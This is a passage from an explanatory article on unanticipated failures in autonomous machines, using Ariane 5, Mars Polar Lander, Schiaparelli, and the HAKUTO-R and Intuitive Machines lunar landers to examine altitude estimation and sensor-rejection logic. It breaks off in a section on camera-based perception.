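# Unanticipated failures in AI-controlled robots, vehicles and spacecraft landings

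## What counts as an unanticipated failure

Before an autonomous machine such as a driverless taxi, delivery robot, drone or lunar lander enters service, its engineers look for ways it could fail and design against those they find. A failure is unanticipated if the engineers either did not consider the chain of events that led to it or dismissed that chain as not credible. Some of these failures begin with missing or misleading measurements, and others with parts that each work as designed but interact badly. Unanticipated failures matter more as machines move from fenced factories to streets they share with the public.

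### The control loop

Nearly all of these machines run the same cycle many times a second. Sensors take measurements. Software uses the measurements to update a state estimate, which describes the machine's position, speed and surroundings. Other software uses that estimate to choose an action, and motors or engines carry it out. The action changes the machine's situation, and the cycle starts again. The table compares a pavement delivery robot, like those in Tallinn, with a lunar lander such as HAKUTO-R Mission 1, which the Japanese company ispace lost in 2023.

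| Step | Pavement delivery robot | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Cameras, radar, wheel sensors | Cameras, laser or radar altimeter, gyroscopes, accelerometers |
| Estimate | Position on a map; kerbs, people and cars nearby | Height, speed and tilt; slope and rocks at the landing site |
| Decide | Drive on, turn, slow down or wait | How hard each engine should push; whether to divert to another site |
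| Act | Wheel motors and brakes | Engines and thrusters |

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a silent failure as one in which a machine keeps running normally on a wrong picture of the world. The paper gives the example of a warehouse robot whose stopping distance is *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*, where *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay between sensing and braking, *a* the deceleration and *m* a safety margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres. If an obstruction means it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, it should slow down or stop. But if an out-of-date map shows the aisle as empty, the low-level controller may accept the command to drive on, and no alarm sounds. Or, who heads the company STATE16, argues for an extra check before each physical action,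 but the stopping-distance calculation does not depend on that proposal.

A lander has much less time to wait for a better measurement, because it cannot park. Gaudet and Furfaro (2021), in *Integrated Guidance and Control for Lunar Landing using a Stabilized Seeker*, simulated a craft of nearly two tonnes that began its powered descent about two kilometres up, at 40 to 50 metres per second. The navigation system updated every fifth of a second, so at first the craft travelled eight to ten metres between updates. China's Chang'e 3 hovered 100 metres above the Moon while it searched for a clear landing spot, but hovering burns fuel, so a lander can only do it briefly.

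### Faults, errors, failures and hazards

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard vocabulary computer engineers use for how things go wrong. A fault is a defect, such as a mistake in the code or a worn sensor. When triggered, a fault produces an error, which is a wrong internal state. In a self-steering machine, the errors to worry about are mostly wrong state estimates. For example, the software places a wall two metres further away than it is, or has no record of a cyclist who is there. A failure is the resulting wrong behaviour that can be seen from outside the system. A fault can lie dormant for a long time, and many errors never become failures, for instance because the next measurement corrects them.

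On this definition, a machine fails when it departs from its written specification or follows one that did not properly describe its job. Leveson (2004), in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, uses "failure" more narrowly. Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied five losses of spacecraft or launchers and found that in most of them the components met their specifications, and so "did not fail", but their combined behaviour was disastrous. Under either definition, a craft can be lost even when every part meets its requirements. The wider definition suits machines in streets better, because nobody can write a specification that covers everything a street may contain.

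A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if circumstances are unfavourable. A robot stalled in the middle of a road is in a hazardous state whether or not a car comes. The operating domain is the set of places, weather, speeds and traffic in which the designers mean the machine to work. The engineering body SAE International defines a Level 4 car as one that drives itself without human help, but only within an operating domain set in advance, such as dry motorways in daytime. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, addresses the risks that arise when a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities.

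### Reliability and safety

A machine is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires, and safe if it does not harm people, property or the environment. The US National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), add that safety is never absolute. They call a system safe when its risk, which combines how often harm occurs and how severe it is, is below the level society will tolerate.

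In June 1996, a reliable part caused the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 on its first flight. The rocket carried two identical inertial reference units, which measure orientation and movement. Their specification required a unit to report any software exception, store the details and shut down its processor. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, a calculation produced a number too large for the 16 bits of memory reserved for it. Both units then shut down as specified, the backup a fraction of a second before the active one. The main computer read diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. The Inquiry Board noted in its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), that the supplier had only followed the specification it received.

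Conversely, a robot can be unreliable but safe. For example, a delivery robot that treats every dark patch on the pavement as an obstacle might stop dozens of times a day and often fail to deliver the groceries, but it harms nobody as long as it stops where standing still is safe.

Leveson told MIT News that engineers learn to treat reliability and safety as the same property, and gave a historical reason. Engineers could exhaustively test the simpler electromechanical systems of the past and remove design errors before use. The remaining causes of accidents were broken components and operators' mistakes, so more reliable components meant fewer accidents. Software has too many possible states to test exhaustively, so design errors remain when the software is put into use, and a more reliable component will repeat them more consistently.

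### Three ways to be surprised

Risk analysts outside robotics have sorted surprises by who knew what. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) and *Black Swans* (Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, 2017), a report on which Aven worked, separate three cases, which carry over well to autonomous machines.

**Unimagined failures** are those that nobody anywhere had thought of. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association gives the example of a new type of virus. It considers such events less likely in industries with strong knowledge and long experience, and counts its own among them. There is much less experience with driverless cars and pavement robots. Even so, clear examples involving machines are hard to find, perhaps because investigators look for someone who already knew of the problem and often find one.

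**Dismissed failures** are those that somebody thought of and judged not credible, as happened with Ariane 5. Its engineers had looked for this kind of overflow and found seven variables at risk. To keep the computer's workload under 80 percent, they protected only four, reasoning that physical limits or a wide margin would keep the other three small. That reasoning was wrong for the variable that overflowed, which depended on horizontal velocity. The software came from Ariane 4, and Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed much faster early in its flight. The Board found no sign that anyone had checked the assumption against trajectory data. The source code also didn't record the reason for the decision, which effectively hid it from outside reviewers.

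Evidence for dismissing a hazard can be misleading. Natural gas can explode in the open air, but until about 1960 specialists accepted that it could not, according to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association. The experiments that supported this view had used too little gas.

**Uncommunicated failures** are those that somebody knew about but the designers did not. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared during its descent in 1999, is probably an example. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and engineers knew that these sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. The software requirements did not include this, so the programmers did not allow for it. In the most likely reconstruction, which Leveson summarises, the software stored the false signal as a touchdown. When it began to use the sensor data 40 metres above the surface, it immediately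 cut the engines, and the craft hit the ground at 22 metres per second. No telemetry confirmed this, and the cause remains unknown.

A rare event is not necessarily a surprise. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association does not count "perfect storms" as surprises, meaning extremes whose frequency experts can calculate well, such as a wave higher than a platform's design limit. Similarly, a burst tyre is not an unanticipated failure for a taxi company that knows and accepts how often tyres burst. The three kinds can overlap. Ariane 5 was also partly a case of missing communication, because the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the units' specification.

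The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association asks for whom an event was unthinkable, and when, rather than treating some accidents as simply unforeseeable. It also shows that the answer changes with scale. If analysts give an accident a probability of 1 in 10,000 on one installation, the chance across a hundred installations is about 1 in 100. An industry can therefore expect a major accident that will surprise the crew involved. A robotaxi operator can likewise forecast that its fleet will have collisions without being able to describe the next one.

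For engineering purposes, a failure is unanticipated if the designers did not foresee it, so the word mostly describes the design process. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the supplier could have exposed the fault in a ground test by feeding the guidance unit simulated acceleration signals matching the predicted flight and turning it on a table to imitate the rocket's rotation. Testing a guidance unit on the trajectory it is about to fly is an ordinary thing to do, so this finding depends little on hindsight, even though after any accident somebody can name a test that would have caught the fault. Hindsight is a bigger concern with failures that nobody imagined. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system. They add that the damage can often be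 limited anyway, just as people can provide lifeboats without listing every reason ships sink.

### How much of this is AI

Robotaxis and delivery robots depend on learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from fitting them to data. Their most important use is perception. To train a network to recognise pedestrians, an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network makes few mistakes on a collection of labelled images. Engineers use this method because nobody could write a description of a pedestrian that works well enough for a busy street.

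Engineers wrote most of the guidance software for the landers and rockets in the accident record by hand, as equations and explicit rules. This was already true of the Apollo landings, in which the astronaut picked the landing spot by moving a control stick and the guidance system flew the trajectory there. Calling these craft "AI-controlled" stretches the term, and neither the loss of Ariane 5 nor that of Mars Polar Lander involved a trained network.

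Their accidents are still evidence about autonomous control, because these systems sensed, estimated, decided and acted with no person able to step in, and one wrong internal value was enough to make a mission fail even though the hardware worked. The accidents can also be unusually well documented. After the Ariane 5 accident, investigators recovered both inertial units from the swamp and savanna near the launch site, read their memories and reproduced the failure in simulation.

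The comparison does not extend to how learned perception behaves in an unfamiliar scene. The Ariane investigators could identify one unprotected conversion and the reasoning for leaving it unprotected. A large neural network has no such line of code to find, and the National Academies consider it impossible at present to find gaps in a network's training by inspecting its internals. Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe the choice between rules and learning as a compromise, because rule-based systems are often easier to verify while learned ones cope better with scale. The settings also differ, since there are no pedestrians on the Moon and a lander descends only once, while a fleet of robots repeats its trips every day and can usually stop.

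Spacecraft are beginning to use learned components, starting with tasks that allow a second try. *LeLaR* (2025) describes an attitude controller, a system that turns a satellite to face a chosen direction, and calls it the first AI-based one to work in orbit. Engineers trained it entirely in simulation and then let it command the reaction wheels of InnoCube, a very small satellite. A review, *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), reports that the learned controller came within one degree on each axis in all seven trials, while the satellite's conventional controller did so in three of seven. The review gives the second figure as context, not as a direct comparison. Seven trials are few in any case. If the two controllers were equally good and the trials independent, a gap this large in either direction would still occur about 7 percent of the time.

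AI control of spacecraft landings is less developed. Working only in simulation, Gaudet and Furfaro trained a network to convert a lander's measurements directly into thrust for four engines, and exposed it to sudden changes of landing site and weakened engines. Landing equipment is also advancing in other ways. In November 2026, NASA (2026) reported a test of SPLICE, a guidance, navigation and control package for precise planetary landings, aboard a remotely piloted drone.

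### The argument for concern

The case for expecting unanticipated failures from AI-controlled machines has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Open environments produce situations that are missing from any list the designers make.
2. No specification fixes what learned components do in those situations.
3. Testing cannot sample enough of those situations.
4. Physical action often leaves no time for recovery, or no safe state to retreat to.

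Therefore some serious failures will first appear in use.

Premise 1 relies on the National Academies' contrast between closed and open worlds. Engineers have fully mapped and modelled a closed world, such as a fenced factory cell. In an open world, a car meets new obstacles, road conditions and vehicles that behave in new ways. What counts as unanticipated depends largely on whether a list of anticipated situations has to name each one separately. Dulac and colleagues argue that a thorough hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accident. A rule to brake for anything solid in the lane covers a fallen sofa that no designer thought of, as long as the sensors detect it.

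Premise 2 is only that nobody has specified in advance what a learned component will do in an unfamiliar scene; the component may still get the scene right. The National Academies hold that one cannot trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. They explain that this boundary is hard to draw because a camera image contains so many separate values that, measured pixel by pixel, every image is far from every other. Existing methods also have difficulty detecting whether a new image resembles the training data, so the machine may not detect that a scene is unfamiliar. A defender of learned systems can reply that hand-written limits, on speed or distance for example, may contain the network's mistakes.

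Premise 3 rests on the gap between the error rates machine learning achieves and the failure rates safety standards allow. The National Academies consider a 5 percent error rate excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, while standards for critical subsystems aim for failure rates below one in a billion. The Academies call this gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. However, the ImageNet figure counts wrong labels per picture, while such standards usually count dangerous failures per hour, and a car that mislabels one frame processes many more before it has to brake. The comparison is therefore a better guide to how rare dangerous failures must be, and how much driving it would take to observe one, than to how often a robotaxi will crash.

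In premise 4, a safe state is a condition the machine can enter when something is wrong, such as standing still off the road. A slow robot on a pavement can usually reach one within a metre. A lander on its final descent has none, and a car at speed in dense traffic is between these two cases. The premise therefore applies more strongly to some machines than to others.

The conclusion does not establish how many such failures there will be or how bad they will be. Commercial jets also act fast and cannot stop in mid-air, but in 2022 their fatality risk was 0.11 per million flights. According to figures the National Academies cite, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. A technology can keep producing surprises and still become very safe if the surprises are rare enough or people have prepared for their consequences.

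## When measurements are missing, late or wrongly rejected

Spacecraft landings are a good first test of the argument for concern because a lander depends heavily on its altitude estimate and cannot stop and wait while that estimate is wrong. Between 2016 and 2025, at least five uncrewed landers crashed or tipped over partly because of problems with this estimate. On two of them, Schiaparelli at Mars and HAKUTO-R Mission 1 at the Moon, the altimeter was working properly.

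### How a lander calculates its altitude

No single instrument gives a lander its altitude throughout the descent. The software calculates it from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which contains gyroscopes to measure rotation and accelerometers to measure acceleration, and corrects the result with a radar or laser altimeter. Between corrections it repeats four steps many times a second:

1. Multiply the rotation rate by the time since the last reading, and add the result to the lander's tilt.
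2. Use the tilt to find how much of the measured acceleration points up or down, and include the pull of gravity, which accelerometers do not register.
3. Multiply this vertical acceleration by the time step, and add the result to the vertical speed.
4. Multiply the vertical speed by the time step, and add the result to the altitude.

Small errors grow quickly in these sums. If the vertical acceleration is wrong by a constant *b*, the altitude is wrong by ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. An acceleration error of 0.001 metres per second squared therefore puts the altitude off by 180 metres after ten minutes. An error in the calculated tilt also affects the altitude. If a lander is braking sideways at 3 metres per second squared and its calculated tilt is off by one degree, the software counts about 0.05 metres per second squared of that braking as vertical, and after a minute the altitude is off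 by more than 90 metres.

An altimeter limits this drift. It sends a pulse of radio waves or light to the ground and times the echo to measure the distance *r* along its beam. If the beam points at an angle *θ* from straight down, the altitude is *r* cos *θ*, so the software needs the tilt from the gyroscopes to calculate it. This altitude is the height above the ground where the beam hits, which may be much higher or lower than the landing site.

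To combine the two sources, engineers commonly use a method called a Kalman filter. Its correction step is:

new altitude = predicted altitude + *K* × (measured altitude − predicted altitude)

The weight *K* equals *P*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* is the variance of the measurement, so it lies between 0 and 1. A variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical size of an error. If the standard deviation is 80 metres for the prediction and 60 metres for the altimeter, *K* is 6,400/(6,400 + 3,600), or 0.64. If the prediction is 5,000 metres and the altimeter reads 5,100, the new altitude is 5,064 metres. Its standard deviation is 48 metres, smaller than that of either source alone.

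### The rejection test

This step assumes that the altimeter is working. If a broken altimeter read 50 kilometres on a lander five kilometres up, a weight of 0.64 would move the estimate by almost 29 kilometres. Engineers therefore usually have the software test each reading first, and discard it if

(measured altitude − predicted altitude)² / expected variance > threshold

The expected variance is *P* + *R*, the variance of the difference between the reading and the prediction when everything is working. In the example it is 10,000, so the standard deviation is 100 metres. With a threshold of 9, the software discards any reading more than 300 metres from the prediction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it also discards about three good readings in every thousand. That does little harm, because the next reading nearly always passes.

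Now suppose the lander flies over the edge of a crater three kilometres deep. The ground is suddenly much further away, though neither instrument has a fault.

| Moment | True height above the ground | Altimeter reading | Predicted altitude | Test value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edge | 4,000 m | 4,050 m | 4,000 m | 0.25 | Used |
| Just past the edge | 6,900 m | 6,900 m | 3,900 m | 900 | Discarded |
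| End of the planned descent | 3,000 m | 3,000 m | 0 m | 900 | Discarded |

The estimate never recovers, because each new prediction starts from the last one. The gap stays at three kilometres, and every correct reading fails the test by the same margin. A textbook Kalman filter partly remedies this by increasing *P* for as long as it receives no corrections. But the standard deviation would have to grow from 100 metres to 1,000 before a three-kilometre gap could pass, and with a good IMU that may take longer than the fuel lasts. These numbers are illustrative and are not the settings ispace used on HAKUTO-R Mission 1, which flew over a cliff about three kilometres high.

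### Schiaparelli: a good radar and a wrong tilt

Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) craft built to test landing on Mars, crashed there in October 2016. Its radar altimeter worked correctly, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016), published a month later. The trouble started with the gyroscopes in its inertial measurement unit (IMU). When the parachute opened, 12 kilometres up and at 1,730 kilometres per hour, the craft swung faster than the IMU could measure. The IMU set a flag to indicate that it was saturated, meaning that the true value was beyond its range.

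According to an independent inquiry's timeline, reproduced by the website West East Space, the software assumed while the flag was up that the craft was turning steadily at the highest rate the IMU could measure. The craft was actually swinging back and forth about two and a half times a second. By the time the flag cleared, the calculated tilt was wrong by about 165 degrees, which would have meant the craft was hanging nearly upside down with its heat shield towards the sky.

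The designers had expected the saturation flag to last 15 milliseconds, but ESA found that it lasted about a second. An error of 165 degrees built up in that time, so 15 milliseconds would have added only two or three degrees. This fits the inquiry's finding, described in Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing*, that the landing would probably have succeeded with a shorter flag.

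For almost a minute the wrong tilt estimate had no visible effect. Then the radar came on and returned accurate distances, which the software multiplied by the cosine of the wrong angle. Cosines are negative for angles between 90 and 180 degrees, so a distance of 5,000 metres, for example, would become an altitude of about −4,800 metres.

The software compared the radar's results with the IMU's, and they disagreed for more than five seconds. It used the radar results anyway, because the designers had reasoned that landing without radar was impossible. Nothing on board checked the tilt, or whether the craft could be below ground while it was hanging from a parachute.

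Three seconds later, Schiaparelli dropped its parachute and back shell about 3.7 kilometres above the ground, instead of between 1.2 and 0.6 kilometres. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) reports that the thrusters then fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, and that the craft switched on the systems it was meant to use after landing.

The engines stopped so soon because the software shut them down once the craft's energy per kilogram fell below a set value. This energy is ½*v*² + *gh*, where *v* is the craft's speed, *h* its altitude and *g* the strength of gravity. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so an altitude of −3,500 metres contributes about −13,000 joules per kilogram. The craft would have had to fall at 160 metres per second to bring the total to zero. Even after 34 seconds of free fall, it hit the ground at only about 150 metres per second.

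This was mainly an uncommunicated failure, since other people knew more about the problem than Schiaparelli's designers did. The designers did not plan for saturation because their parachute models predicted rotation rates far below the IMU's limit. For the same reason, nobody measured how the IMU behaved at that limit when the project accepted it from the supplier. But whoever built the flag had thought about saturation, and engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had studied this kind of swinging closely for the Curiosity rover's landing in 2012. The failure was also partly one of dismissal, since the project relied on a model that made the event look impossible, and the inquiry judged that model not cautious enough.

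### HAKUTO-R Mission 1: correct readings discarded

Schiaparelli's software used its altimeter even though the readings had failed a consistency check, and the lander crashed. HAKUTO-R Mission 1 also crashed in April 2023, after its software stopped using its altimeter because of a similar inconsistency.

ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) describes a descent that began about 100 kilometres above the Moon and went as planned for about an hour. The laser readings had come to agree with the altitude from the IMU. Then the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where it was due to land, and the measured altitude rose by about three kilometres. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and shut out the altimeter from then on.

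When the calculated altitude reached zero, the lander was about five kilometres above the surface. It was otherwise as it should have been at touchdown, upright and descending at less than one metre per second. At that speed it would have needed almost an hour and a half to reach the ground, but its fuel ran out first, and it fell and hit the surface at more than 100 metres per second.

The jump at the rim accounts for three of the five kilometres, but ispace's announcement does not explain the other two. An estimate drifts once it stops receiving corrections, and the ground may have dropped further inside the crater, so either could have contributed.

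Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said at a briefing covered by SpaceNews that the company had deliberately chosen the filter to make the lander more robust if a sensor failed. The filter suited the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, where a sudden three-kilometre jump in the altitude reading would almost certainly mean a broken altimeter. ispace moved the landing to Atlas Crater after the critical design review of February 2021, when a project normally settles its detailed design. Ujiie said the company had wanted to get the most benefit from the mission for itself and its customers.

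Engineers ran many landing simulations, but ispace concluded that these had not adequately included the terrain along the new route. The US company Draper wrote the landing software, but ispace took the blame because the problem lay in the requirements it had given Draper.

Like the loss of Ariane 5, this accident came from an assumption that was sound for one flight path and wrong for another. It was an uncommunicated failure. Any route to a site inside a crater crosses the rim, so the people who chose the site had the information they needed, but it either didn't reach the filter's requirements or reached them in a form that changed nothing. It would have been a dismissed failure if someone had considered a jump caused by terrain and ruled it out, but ispace's account gives no sign of that.

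### IM-1 and IM-2: no laser, then a noisy one

Intuitive Machines, a Houston company, has reached the Moon twice under a programme in which NASA pays private companies to deliver cargo. Both landers ended up on their sides. Tim Crain, the company's chief technology officer, discussed both landings in an interview with the magazine Aerospace America (2025).

The IM-1 lander had no working laser rangefinder when it tried to land in February 2024. Somebody had left it switched off before launch, and nobody could turn it on from Earth. The controllers knew this well before the landing attempt. The lander reached the surface too fast, broke a leg and tipped over, as SpacePolicyOnline's *IM-2's Imperfect Landing Due to Altimeter Interference, South Pole Lighting Conditions* (2025) recounts. Some of its instruments still worked for several days.

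For IM-2, in March 2025, the company added checks to make sure the rangefinder was on. This time the rangefinder picked up optical noise even when its laser was not firing. Engineers spent three orbits trying to get a clean signal and failed. The lander, Athena, could have stayed in orbit for up to 11 more days, but the Moon turns underneath an orbiting craft, so a delay would have meant a different landing site. Athena needed maps of crater landmarks to track its horizontal position, and its maps did not cover that site. The team decided to land where it had maps and hoped the noise would change on the way down.

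The noise did not change, and Athena hit the ground at 10 to 13 metres per second while its software calculated an altitude of about 400 metres. It was still moving fast because the calculated altitude was too high, whereas Schiaparelli and HAKUTO-R Mission 1 finished braking in mid-air because theirs was too low. Athena came to rest on its side near the edge of a crater, and its batteries were dead about 12 hours later.

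The company's chief executive, Steve Altemus, gave investors two further causes, according to Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines' CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* (2025). The Sun is low near the south pole, and the long shadows and dim light made precise navigation harder. The crater maps came from images a NASA orbiter took from 100 kilometres up, which did not accurately show how the craters would look from lower down in polar light. Altemus did not say how much each cause contributed. Crain's figure of 400 metres suggests that the altimeter was the main reason for the hard impact. Poor crater recognition would have mattered more for where Athena came down.

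This is also the case where AI in the modern sense may have played a part. Altemus said the company was feeding Athena's images into its machine learning algorithms to improve crater tracking, which suggests a learned component, though he did not specify whether one was already in use on IM-2. If so, the difference between the orbiter's images and the view during descent was a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations in the training or test data and those that arise in use.

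The team knew about the noisy altimeter before Athena began its descent, so that failure was not unanticipated. They took a gamble, but the alternative also had a real downside. The trouble with crater recognition is harder to classify. Everyone who plans a polar landing knows that the Sun is low there, so the engineers most likely expected the shadows but underestimated their effect. That would make it a dismissed failure rather than an unimagined one.

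### HAKUTO-R Mission 2: readings that came too late

ispace tried again on 6 June 2025 with a lander named RESILIENCE. According to the company's analysis, ispace (2025), the craft was nearly vertical in the final phase, but valid readings from its laser rangefinder arrived late and it could not slow down enough. The last data from the lander showed it 193 metres up and moving at 42 metres per second, as Payload's *ispace Blames Faulty Hardware for Failed Lunar Landing* reported.

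The delay left little time to brake. At 42 metres per second, a lander covers 193 metres in less than five seconds. To stop in that distance, it must decelerate at *v*²/(2*h*), or about 4.6 metres per second squared. The engine must also cancel lunar gravity, which brings the total to about 6.2, nearly four times the thrust needed to hover. So even a perfect reading at that moment would have helped only a lander with plenty of spare thrust. ispace did not report the altitude its software was using before the valid readings came. If that altitude was too high, as on Athena, it would explain why the lander braked too gently.

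ispace found no mistake in how it had installed the rangefinder and no abnormal tilt. It concluded that the instrument had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. Payload adds that the lunar surface may have reflected less light than expected and that the lander's high speed may have contributed. The rangefinder was on its first flight, because the supplier of the earlier model had stopped making it.

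ispace cleared the guidance software of blame. That verdict depends on what one expects of the software. It may well have met its requirements, but the lander had no visual sensor as a second way to judge its height, so the design as a whole relied on a new instrument working on time. ispace reached its conclusions in 18 days and announced an outside review at the same time, so they may not be the last word.

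RESILIENCE is the hardest of these cases to classify. Laser rangefinders are known to have trouble with weak echoes, so somebody had surely thought of late readings in general. The failure was dismissed if ispace's engineers judged that the new model would be good enough, or uncommunicated if the supplier knew of a limit that ispace did not. Dismissal seems more likely, given how much the design depended on the instrument, but it cannot be confirmed from ispace's account.

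### Which instrument to doubt

When two measurements disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. The designers of Schiaparelli and HAKUTO-R Mission 1 decided in advance to suspect the altimeter, and in both cases the altimeter was right. Spaceflight101 notes that Schiaparelli's design allowed for radar faults but treated the IMU result as error-free.

A rule of always trusting the altimeter might have saved HAKUTO-R Mission 1. It would not have helped Schiaparelli, which used its radar readings but combined them with a wrong estimate of its tilt. It would have been a poor rule for Athena, because the altimeter was faulty.

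A looser threshold does not solve the problem either. In the worked example, the threshold would have to rise from 9 to 900 for the software to accept a jump of three kilometres. The software would then also accept a reading from a broken altimeter that was wrong by 2.9 kilometres, and one such reading would move the estimate by almost two kilometres.

There are better options, each with a weakness:

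- **Predicting the terrain.** If the software has a map of the crater, it can expect the jump, and a correct reading will pass the test. But it must know where it is. Where the ground drops 300 metres per kilometre, a horizontal error of one kilometre makes the expected reading wrong by 300 metres, which is already at the threshold. Landers find their horizontal position partly by recognising craters, and that was one of the things that went badly on IM-2.
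- **Counting rejections.** If good readings fail the test three times in a thousand, two independent failures in a row should happen less than once in 100,000 tries. A long run of failures therefore means that something is wrong with the altimeter, the prediction or the assumptions behind the test. It does not tell the software which of them to drop.
- **Checking for impossible values.** This would have caught Schiaparelli's negative altitude. It might also have caught the error on HAKUTO-R Mission 1, where the lander went on descending from a supposed altitude of zero without touching anything. Many wrong values are perfectly possible, though. Nothing is odd about a lander being 400 metres up.

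Another instrument of a different type can settle the disagreement if it does not share the others' weaknesses. Both companies are taking this approach. IM-3, the next Intuitive Machines lander, is to carry rangefinders from two suppliers and a speed sensor that does not depend on lighting, and ispace plans to add more landing sensors.

No landing has yet tested these changes. Payload had listed four attempts for 2026: Griffin-1, Blue Origin's Blue Moon, Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost Mission 2 and China's Chang'e 7. By mid-November, none had launched. China called off the Chang'e 7 launch in August, and Scientific American reported that the mission would wait until at least 2027. According to Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026), Griffin-1 was still targeted for late 2026, while IM-3, Blue Moon and Blue Ghost Mission 2 were due in 2027.

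When a test discards a bad reading and the landing goes well, there is no inquiry to record it, so the public record contains mostly cases in which the test failed. These accidents therefore don't show that rejection tests do more harm than good. Drones and pavement robots run the same kind of calculation when they check satellite positions against their own motion sensors.

### Were these ordinary engineering mistakes?

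A sceptic could say that these accidents teach us nothing special about autonomous machines. In one, somebody left a switch off. In another, the project changed its landing site and did not simulate the new route properly. In a third, the project never measured how its IMU behaved at the limit of its range. The remedies that the Schiaparelli inquiry recommended are standard practice: model the worst case, check values for plausibility and verify what suppliers deliver. Competent teams also succeed. Firefly's first Blue Ghost lander touched down in the same month as IM-2 and completed its two-week mission.

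Within five weeks of the crash, ESA reproduced Schiaparelli's behaviour in a computer simulation by feeding the control system the erroneous data. Engineers could have run that simulation before launch if they had thought to include saturation. A simulated flight over the rim of Atlas Crater would probably have exposed ispace's problem too.

But an ordinary mistake can still have an unanticipated result. The argument depends on why the designers' lists were incomplete, and here the sceptic has a point against premise 1, which holds that open environments produce situations missing from any list. Atlas Crater existed long before the project began, and the designers' list omitted it because of how the project handled a late change. Better management could have fixed that.

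Two of the causes give premise 1 more support. According to Spaceflight101's report on the inquiry, the way a parachute opens at supersonic speed is inherently hard to model. IM-2 came down closer to the south pole than any craft before it, so nobody had pictures from a landing in that light. But both are gaps in knowledge about fairly simple places, without traffic or people.

The evidence for premise 4, that physical action often leaves no time for recovery, is stronger. Schiaparelli's software shut down the engines eight seconds after it accepted the radar results. No one on Earth could have intervened, because a radio signal from Mars takes minutes to arrive. HAKUTO-R Mission 1 is a partial exception. The lander spent some time descending slowly from five kilometres up, it stayed in contact until it crashed, and a radio signal from the Moon takes little more than a second. This left some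 time to notice the error, but no team had prepared a way to use that time.

Careful engineering would have caught most of these errors one at a time, but a team may not be able to tell when it has caught them all. Jan Woerner, then ESA's director general, said that if Schiaparelli's IMU had not saturated and the craft had landed, ESA would probably not have found the other weak spots. The software would still have had no check for an impossible altitude, and ESA was already preparing a larger lander for its next mission to Mars.

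## When a machine detects a scene but misreads it

HAKUTO-R Mission 1 crashed because its software rejected a correct altimeter reading over a cliff as a sensor fault. Machines on streets are more prone to this kind of mistake because their software has to interpret camera images, which contain millions of numbers where an altimeter reading has one. From those numbers it must work out that a red light applies to this crossing, or that a person is about to step off the kerb.

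A measurement is bad if the sensor's output does not match what is in front of it, like the noise from Athena's rangefinder. In a misreading, the measurement is good but the software interprets it wrongly. One practical way to tell them apart is to show the recorded data to a person. If the person can see the red light in the image, the camera worked and the mistake came later. Replacing the camera with a better one would then do little to fix the problem, because the software already had a clear image.

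### From pixels to predicted movements

Designs vary, but many driverless cars and delivery robots go through roughly these steps:

1. **Measure.** A camera records the brightness and colour of each pixel. A lidar, or laser scanner, measures distance as a laser altimeter does, but in many directions. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo after 400 nanoseconds comes from an object 60 metres away.
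2. **Detect and classify.** A trained network draws boxes around likely objects and gives each box a score for every label on a fixed list, such as car, bicycle or pedestrian.
3. **Track.** The software matches boxes from one moment to the next. If a box moves 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, the object is moving at 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking pace.
4. **Predict.** Other software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The label often matters here, because cars usually follow lanes and pedestrians often cross them.
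5. **Plan.** The machine chooses a path that keeps clear of the predicted positions.

An error in the second step can cause errors in all the later ones. If the software labels a pedestrian as a car, it may measure her position to within centimetres and still predict that she will continue along the lane.

At a traffic signal, the software has to identify both the colour of a light and which traffic the light is for. A robot can correctly identify a green light and still be wrong to go, because the light was for the cars.

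### What training leaves open

Training adjusts a classifier to minimise its average loss, or penalty for mistakes, on the labelled images. The usual loss for one image is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label. If *p* is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if *p* is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

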